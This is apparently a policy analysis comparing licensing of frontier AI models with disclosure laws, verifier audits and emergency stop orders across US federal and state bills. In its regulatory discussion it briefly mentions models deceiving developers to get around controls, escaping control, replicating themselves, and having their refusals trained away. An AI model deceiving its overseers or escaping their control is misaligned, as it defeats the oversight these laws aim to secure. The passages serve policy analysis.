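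The basic economic argument is that applying for a licence costs money whatever the applicant's size. Reason (2023) argued that big companies can afford to negotiate with officials and can push for requirements that keep newcomers out. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, thousands of apps might share one model's security flaws. If every employer used the same screening tool, a job applicant it rejected might be rejected everywhere. The few developers might also influence what people could say and what they came to believe.

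In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as a pen maker can't guarantee what people will write. He reasoned that a regulator who wants such a guarantee will allow the public only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the developer's own staff will still have the full model, which they can alter and use to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argued, this unequal access could make a few companies stronger than governments and would give everyone else a reason to steal the weights.

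Howard accepted that a licence would be merely unnecessary if AI progress levels off. His argument therefore assumes, like the case for licensing, that AI may become extremely powerful. The gap he feared already exists without a licence, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their best models. A licence that applied only to deployment would widen it, because staff could keep using a model internally while the public waited for the review.

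Supporters reply that the cost of training keeps out far more companies than a permit would. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its top speed, a training run at S. 5616's limit of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A company that can raise that much can probably pay for an application. The reply is much weaker for RAAIA's medium-concern tier, which starts at 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million. Developers in that tier would not need permits, but a small company would notice the expense of the monthly tests.

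Besides its fee exemptions, RAAIA would offer support for small businesses. thezvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense of approval regulation is testing before the agency's decision. The FDA charged about $4 million to review a new drug with clinical data in 2024, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 that the median cost of a single pivotal trial, the kind that supports approval, was $19 million, which no waiver covers. A fee waiver for AI developers would have the same limitation unless the government also paid for some of the testing.

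The U.S. Senate bill's statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants" only declares Congress's view. The bill's definition of a developer works against that goal by including anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. A start-up that downloaded a covered open-weight model and spent $10,000 adapting it for law firms would have to follow the federal testing and cybersecurity standards. Before selling the result, it would also have to run the government's evaluation and notify the Under Secretary. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. A federal bill could easily copy that exemption.

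Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing was unenforceable, because malicious developers would ignore it and training would keep getting cheaper. They cited Falcon, an open language model trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips over two months for an estimated cost of under $1 million. Even at top speed, those chips would have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, which is below RAAIA's lowest threshold and less than a hundredth of S. 5616's. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies that rent out computing power can often see the far larger training runs that frontier models need.

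Falling training costs are a stronger objection. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. If costs fell fourfold each year, the same drop would take just over three years. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

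A licensing requirement could drive out law-abiding start-ups and leave only a few companies in the market, while criminals and foreign governments carried on regardless. That would be the worst outcome for everyone except the licence holders. It is less likely while a frontier training run needs a very large data centre, because criminals would struggle to hide one.

Carpenter and Ezell raise the concern that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms, because officials can follow a handful of developers closely but might lose track of hundreds. They say this is unproven, but if they are right, a regulator might not welcome new entrants, since they would make the industry harder to oversee.

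The estimates of training costs come from AI development, but the claim that a licence would push out competitors is based on analogy with other licensed industries and on the reasonable assumption that paperwork is harder for small firms. The companies' later behaviour does not settle whether that claim is right. Altman had turned against prior approval by 2025, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint as an attempt to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If OpenAI once saw a licence as protection from competitors, it evidently no longer thought the protection outweighed the drawbacks.

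### The cost of waiting

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top model on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, typically kept first place for about seven weeks. Reviews in older industries take much longer.

| Review | Time | Compared with seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drug | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 6 times |
| FDA, medical device similar to one already on sale | Often 4 to 5 months | About 3 times |
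| NRC, NuScale's first small reactor | About 41 months | 26 times |
| RAAIA's limit for one permit | 60 days | 1.2 times |
| S. 5616's limit for a review | 90 days | 1.8 times |

The FDA's target for these medical devices is also 90 days, but the clock stops while the company answers questions, so the full process often takes considerably longer. Reviews under S. 5616 could be delayed in the same way, because AI reviewers would also have questions for developers.

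NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review in August 2020 and issued the final certification rule in January 2023. By then the company wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed another approval. The second review took less than two years, so regulators can speed up once they know a design. AI developers change their designs far more often than reactor companies do, so their reviewers might benefit less from experience.

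A developer can keep its lead through a slow review if its competitors wait just as long. If two companies finish their models seven weeks apart and each waits 90 days, the first still reaches the market seven weeks ahead. But if officials take 90 days to review the first model and 30 to review the second, the second goes on sale 11 days before the first. Uneven review times therefore harm competition more than long ones, and an agency could reduce the problem by publishing how long each review took.

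Customers lose the use of the model in either case. Under RAAIA, developers could also face the delay twice, before training and again before deployment. If a developer left 100,000 rented chips idle for the first 60 days, at $2 an hour each, it would waste $288 million. More likely, the developer would apply early and use the chips for something else in the meantime.

Testing could take longer than the official review. A laboratory study with novices might use up the seven weeks before the developer applied. Some of this testing already happens without a licence, so licensing would be responsible only for the additional time, which nobody has measured.

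The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law made approval stricter. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier, and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. The finding is a reason to take the harm from delay seriously, but it doesn't show how many useful AI models a licence would hold back.

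The closest thing to direct evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials reportedly cleared for wide release 12 days after its restricted launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman had announced the restriction as "bad news". The episode shows that officials can act quickly on one model when its developer is pressing them. The quality of the review is hard to judge because the government published no criteria.

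ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, has proposed automatic approval for applications that involve no significant increase in capability. Routine updates would then not have to wait for a full review. The developer would still need to test the new version to show that it qualified, and the regulator would have to compare it with the last version it had fully reviewed, so that developers could not avoid review by splitting a large upgrade into small ones.

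### Models that anyone can download

RAAIA's deployment permit assumes that a developer keeps control of its model. thezvi finds that a downloadable model would fail most of the permit's factors, no matter how careful its developer was.

| Deployment factor | Could a downloadable model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evidence of robust alignment | Only for the original version, because users can train away its refusals |
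| Tracing how people use it | No, since users run copies on their own computers |
| Preventing use in countries without adequate AI laws | No |
| Controlling later modifications | No |
| Monitoring and shutdown | No, because the developer cannot reach the copies |
| Danger of advancing AI, surviving or replicating | Depends on what the model can do |
| Danger of catastrophic attacks | Depends on what the model can do without its refusals |

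Section 8(k) of the bill seems intended to address this problem. It directs the agency to consider "both the risks and benefits" of open-source frontier systems. The risks include the difficulty of taking a dangerous model off the market, and the benefits include "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent" development. The section also forbids automatic decisions, so officials would have to judge each open model on all the factors. In the letter to *Reason*, Green-Lowe described the bill's rules as "narrowly targeted", and most open models would indeed never need a permit, because they would be well below the high-concern tier.

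thezvi found the instruction almost comical. In his view, a model dangerous enough to be high-concern should not have public weights at all, although its developer might safely publish the source code or training data. Howard agreed that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one, even if its developer trains it in exactly the same way. He concluded that the guarantees were the wrong thing to ask for.

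Section 8(k) could still matter in one situation, when a model is high-concern only because it is near the frontier and no one has yet found a dangerous capability. If experts removed the model's refusals and still could not get it to do anything dangerous, the lack of a shutdown switch would matter much less, and the agency could reasonably approve the release. Such approval would become harder as models improved. The agency could also let the developer sell access first and publish the weights after several months of use without serious trouble.

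The U.S. Senate bill is simpler. It counts an open-source release as deployment, with the same test, notice and possible veto as any other. The test is whether a model has sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs, but the bill does not require testers to remove those safeguards first. The Under Secretary would approve open models too easily if refusals counted as safeguards, and otherwise would approve only open models that lacked the dangerous ability altogether.

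Howard argues for openness by comparing AI with ordinary software. Most websites rely on open-source programs, and security experts around the world find and repair the flaws. Evidence from AI itself also supports openness, since open weights help outside researchers study how models work. The software comparison is weaker for repairs, because the owner of a web server wants to install a fix, while someone using a model to plan an attack will keep the old version.

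People on both sides accept that developers cannot recall a downloaded model, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from open frontier models. The answer may depend on the threat. A company can use an AI model to find and fix flaws in its own software before a criminal exploits them, but there is no equally quick way to protect a population without immunity to a new virus.

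### Developers outside the United States

A licence need not put American companies at a disadvantage at home if foreign competitors need one too. S. 5616 would treat a foreign company that sells Americans access to its models like a domestic one. If the company ignored a prohibition, a court could make it hard for it to do business, because such companies usually need American payment services and bank accounts.

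Downloadable models are much harder to control, and in 2026 the leading ones came from Chinese companies. S. 5616 would forbid a foreign developer to publish a prohibited model where Americans could get it, but a developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the ban. The bill also defines deployment as something the *developer* does, so under its wording an American cloud company that offered customers an unaltered Chinese model would not be deploying it. If the company fine-tuned the model first, it would become a developer and the law would apply. Congress would probably want to correct this, since the bill would discourage American companies from adding safeguards to foreign models.

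RAAIA would go further by requiring a permit to possess a high-concern model's weights, including for Americans who downloaded them from abroad. Regulators could enforce this against companies, but enforcing it against individuals would require searching private computers, which is close to the surveillance Howard warned about.

Open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. If an American developer had to wait 90 days to sell a new model, and a foreign rival published a comparable one for download about 120 days after the American model was ready, the American company would have the market to itself for one month instead of four. But foreign developers might fall further behind, because some of them learn from the outputs of American models and would have to wait for those too.

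The gap limits how much an American refusal could improve safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few years now looks too long for a licence that only one country enforces, since an equivalent model might be available for download within months. Four months gives software companies enough time to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find. It is probably too short to secure the machines that print DNA, which Howard suggested but admitted would be a big job. A licence would therefore protect more against hacking than against biological weapons, unless China also restricted the release of dangerous models.

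The broader claim that regulation would let China win is a prediction, and its supporters apply it to very different laws. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that opponents of New York's bill said it would let China take the lead in AI, although the bill required no licence. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that the bill only put the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A 90-day wait would burden developers much more than a disclosure rule, so the argument is stronger against licensing, but how strong depends on how long reviews take and whether foreign models can avoid them.

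## Audits, disclosure and stop orders compared with a licence

Since 2024, American legislators have written several laws and bills that address catastrophic AI risks without requiring a licence for any model. They require developers to publish safety plans, allow outside audits or stop when the government orders them to. All of these measures are easier to administer than a licensing system, but most would let a developer release a model while its safety is still in doubt.

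In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warned that a rule often does not fit the harm its supporters have in mind. For example, officials can use a registry to find out whom to call after an accident, but it does nothing to prevent one. Guha and colleagues also warned that a rule serving one goal can work against another, and that governments may lack the staff and technical methods to carry rules out.

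To compare the instruments, suppose a large developer has trained a chatbot called Juniper with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to start selling access on 1 June. In its safety study, four of 40 volunteers grew a harmless virus using only the internet, and eight of another 40 did so with Juniper's help. The 95% confidence interval for Juniper's effect on a novice's chance of success runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. A study five times as large would probably show whether Juniper helps novices, and would take, say, four months.

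Under a permit system like RAAIA's, the developer would probably have to run the larger study or restrict Juniper's help with biology before it could sell anything.

### Self-certification in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to a licence than any state law that followed. Under its first version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later changes to the model, and certify the determination to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

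No official had to approve the certificate. A developer that could not honestly sign one could still train its model if it took precautions, including cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down. It could also release the model with reasonable safeguards unless an unreasonable risk remained, which the developer would judge for itself.

Juniper's developer could not honestly exclude a rise of 25 points, so it would have to rely on the safeguards. If it thought Juniper's refusals were good enough, it could put the model on sale on 1 June. The state could sue later if it disagreed. The threat of perjury would deter a developer from lying about a bad result, but it might also discourage the developer from running a study that could produce one.

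The legislature weakened the bill over the summer, and the final version dropped the certificate, the new office and the perjury penalty. Developers would instead have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, follow a written safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. For most violations, the Attorney General could seek penalties only if the developer had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under that version, Juniper's small study would have mattered mainly as evidence in a lawsuit after a disaster.

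Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that its rules did not depend on whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies to S. 5616 and most later laws as well, including the one he signed a year later.

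### Disclosure laws in three states

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

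Juniper would go on sale on time. Its developer would publish a summary of the study, and a biologist who read it might notice how few volunteers took part. If the company's framework required it to hold back any model shown to give a statistically significant advantage, Juniper would pass, because the result was not significant. The state can punish the company for breaking its own rule but not for choosing a weak one.

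SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face probably would not have qualified under that heading. It might have qualified under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Nobody would have reviewed models in advance, but the state could have sued over a release before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

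Illinois's SB 315 is the third of these laws, none of which makes a developer wait for an official's permission. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes all three as closely related and lists them as laws the federal bill would displace.

### Verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, licenses the organisations that check developers, but not the models. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. This duty resembles a licence but is a form of registration, because the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it because a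 model is dangerous. Developers that ignore the duty face a fine of $10,000 a day.

To become a verifier, an organisation must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The largest developers must hire a verifier and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and its assessment must cover internal use.

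The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual test for a private verifier, because it requires a judgement that is as much political as technical. A verifier can examine whether Juniper helps people grow viruses, but must then weigh that risk against the value of faster medical research and cheaper software. Two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions even if they agreed on all the facts about Juniper.

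A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

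For Juniper, a good verifier would probably recommend the larger study and tighter limits on biology. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Sales could continue throughout. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to respond, but it does not expressly penalise one that responds by rejecting the advice. It does require the Under Secretary to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", and strong rules could close this gap.

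Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools of this kind, so that the government could push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent. Without them, the bill gives the government few options between a recommendation and an emergency order.

The verifiers have more reason than most auditors to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, the bill gives verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

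The system also depends on organisations that barely exist. Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a similar problem with another federal plan, commenting that its audits and severe-risk evaluations would rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A licensing agency would face the same shortage, but under licensing the shortage would delay models, while under the FRONTIER Act developers can continue without a verifier.

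### Emergency orders

If a verifier decides that a model's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. With or without a referral, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. This power applies to a case like the Hugging Face breach, which S. 5616 would not have covered.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding on the current facts. A provisional order followed by a final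 order could therefore keep Juniper off the market for 135 days, just long enough for the larger study.

It is less clear whether the Secretary could issue these orders. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Read literally, it is enough that the risk exists now, even if the disaster might come years later. An ambiguous study of 80 volunteers doesn't show that a disaster is about to happen, which is what most people would take "imminent" to mean, but a cautious Secretary could use the literal reading against Juniper. A court would overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A Secretary who favoured the industry could just as easily wait until a plot was under way.

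Even a cautious Secretary might find out too late. The developer must publish its report on a new model no later than its release, so officials may get no advance warning. The verifier would probably know about Juniper earlier, but it must alert the Secretary only if it considers the risk imminent.

How much a delay in issuing a stop order matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer sells access through its own servers and a novice needs six months to grow a dangerous virus, an order after two months could still cut off the model's help before the novice finishes. No order can recall published weights, so disclosure and stop orders are a much poorer substitute for a licence when a model is open-weight.

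The bill has stronger safeguards than RAAIA against abuse of these powers. It requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders and state how the developer could get the order lifted. It also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This last provision responds to the June 2026 export controls, but an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary concerns about foreign access to technology.

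### Anthropic's draft and the 45-day bill

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers a narrower version. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters account of Politico reporting on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

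These thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is who decides whether to suspend a model. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could do so. This procedure would fit the Supreme Court's rules on censorship much better than RAAIA's does.

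The draft would do very little about Juniper. The department would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent, using a study that cannot rule out that the model has no effect. The developer would also have little reason to pay for the larger study. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", but the government could do so only once the danger was fairly well established. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

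A Senate bill would instead have given the government 45 days of access to models before release. Opponents blocked it in September 2026. Early access keeps officials from first learning about a model on the day it goes on sale. In 45 days, government testers could try to get past Juniper's refusals and give it classified test questions, but they couldn't finish a four-month study. Officials who were still unsure after 45 days would need a separate power to keep the model off the market.

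| Instrument | When the government can stop a release | Main source of evidence | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version | Through the courts, after a violation | Developer | Developer certifies that it can exclude a hazardous capability, or adopts safeguards |
| SB 1047, final version | After harm, or when a threat is imminent | Developer and yearly auditor | State proves a violation |
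| SB 53 | No specific power | Developer | State proves that the developer broke a disclosure duty or its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | No express power | Licensed verifier | Verifier judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | At any time, if the risk is imminent | Officials, verifier and developer | Secretary shows adequate evidence |
| Anthropic's draft | When a judge agrees | Registered evaluator | Government proves an imminent risk |
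| RAAIA permit | Before release | Developer | Developer earns a passing score |

Only the permit would reliably keep Juniper off the market while the evidence was inconclusive. If the larger study later showed that Juniper was harmless, customers would have lost four months of a useful product.

### Why legislators chose weaker instruments

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say it would control the worst risks with little burden on the rest of the industry. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that rules must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that the bill focuses on the few companies building the most advanced models. A licence could also be limited to those companies, so the sponsors' argument explains the bill's thresholds better than it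 explains why the bill doesn't require a licence.

Uncertainty about testing is a better explanation. Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than laws can, so Congress should set a general standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. If a verifier uses a bad test, the developer gets bad advice, but a licensing agency that uses one may ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Legislators who doubt the tests have good reason to attach milder consequences to the results.

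Votes are also much easier to find for disclosure than for a licence. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The large developers already publish frameworks and test their models, so a law requiring this would change less of what they do than a licence would.

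Even disclosure has met strong opposition. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

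The administration's attitude to AI risk changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, a shift that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls remarkable. By then the drafters of the main federal bill were working from state laws. The introduction to the interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper that traces the June draft's duties to California, New York and Illinois. Each of those states had settled for disclosure partly because of what governors would sign, so the choice in Congress reflects those compromises as well as any judgement about licensing.

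### Federal override of state laws

The federal bills offer companies relief from state rules in return for new duties. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. Bullock judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful overall.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The auditing category expressly includes any requirement to obtain "approval as a condition of" developing or releasing a model. The act would therefore almost certainly stop states from licensing frontier models to prevent catastrophes, and it would not create a federal licence instead.

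On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a revised summary that would change the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. A state licence would presumably count as more protective, though companies would challenge that in court.

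The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. None of the reported changes would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

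### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put their margin at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI seems to have mattered to voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines AI with data centres, so it may include voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no view on licensing models.

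Calls for stronger powers have returned. Jayapal's charter framework includes a licence, and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill could lead to one. In November the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would be a stop order, and most of the new proposals are closer to it than to a licence.

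The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a licensing law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", so he would probably veto a licensing law unless another serious incident changed his mind. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

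The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it began with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December, but his disagreement with Trahan makes that timetable look optimistic. Any bill, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

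States may act sooner. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to bring it back in the coming session. Fiefia told a panel in Washington on 1 December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but that the federal proposal's three-year freeze on state laws was too long because three years is "a lifetime in AI".
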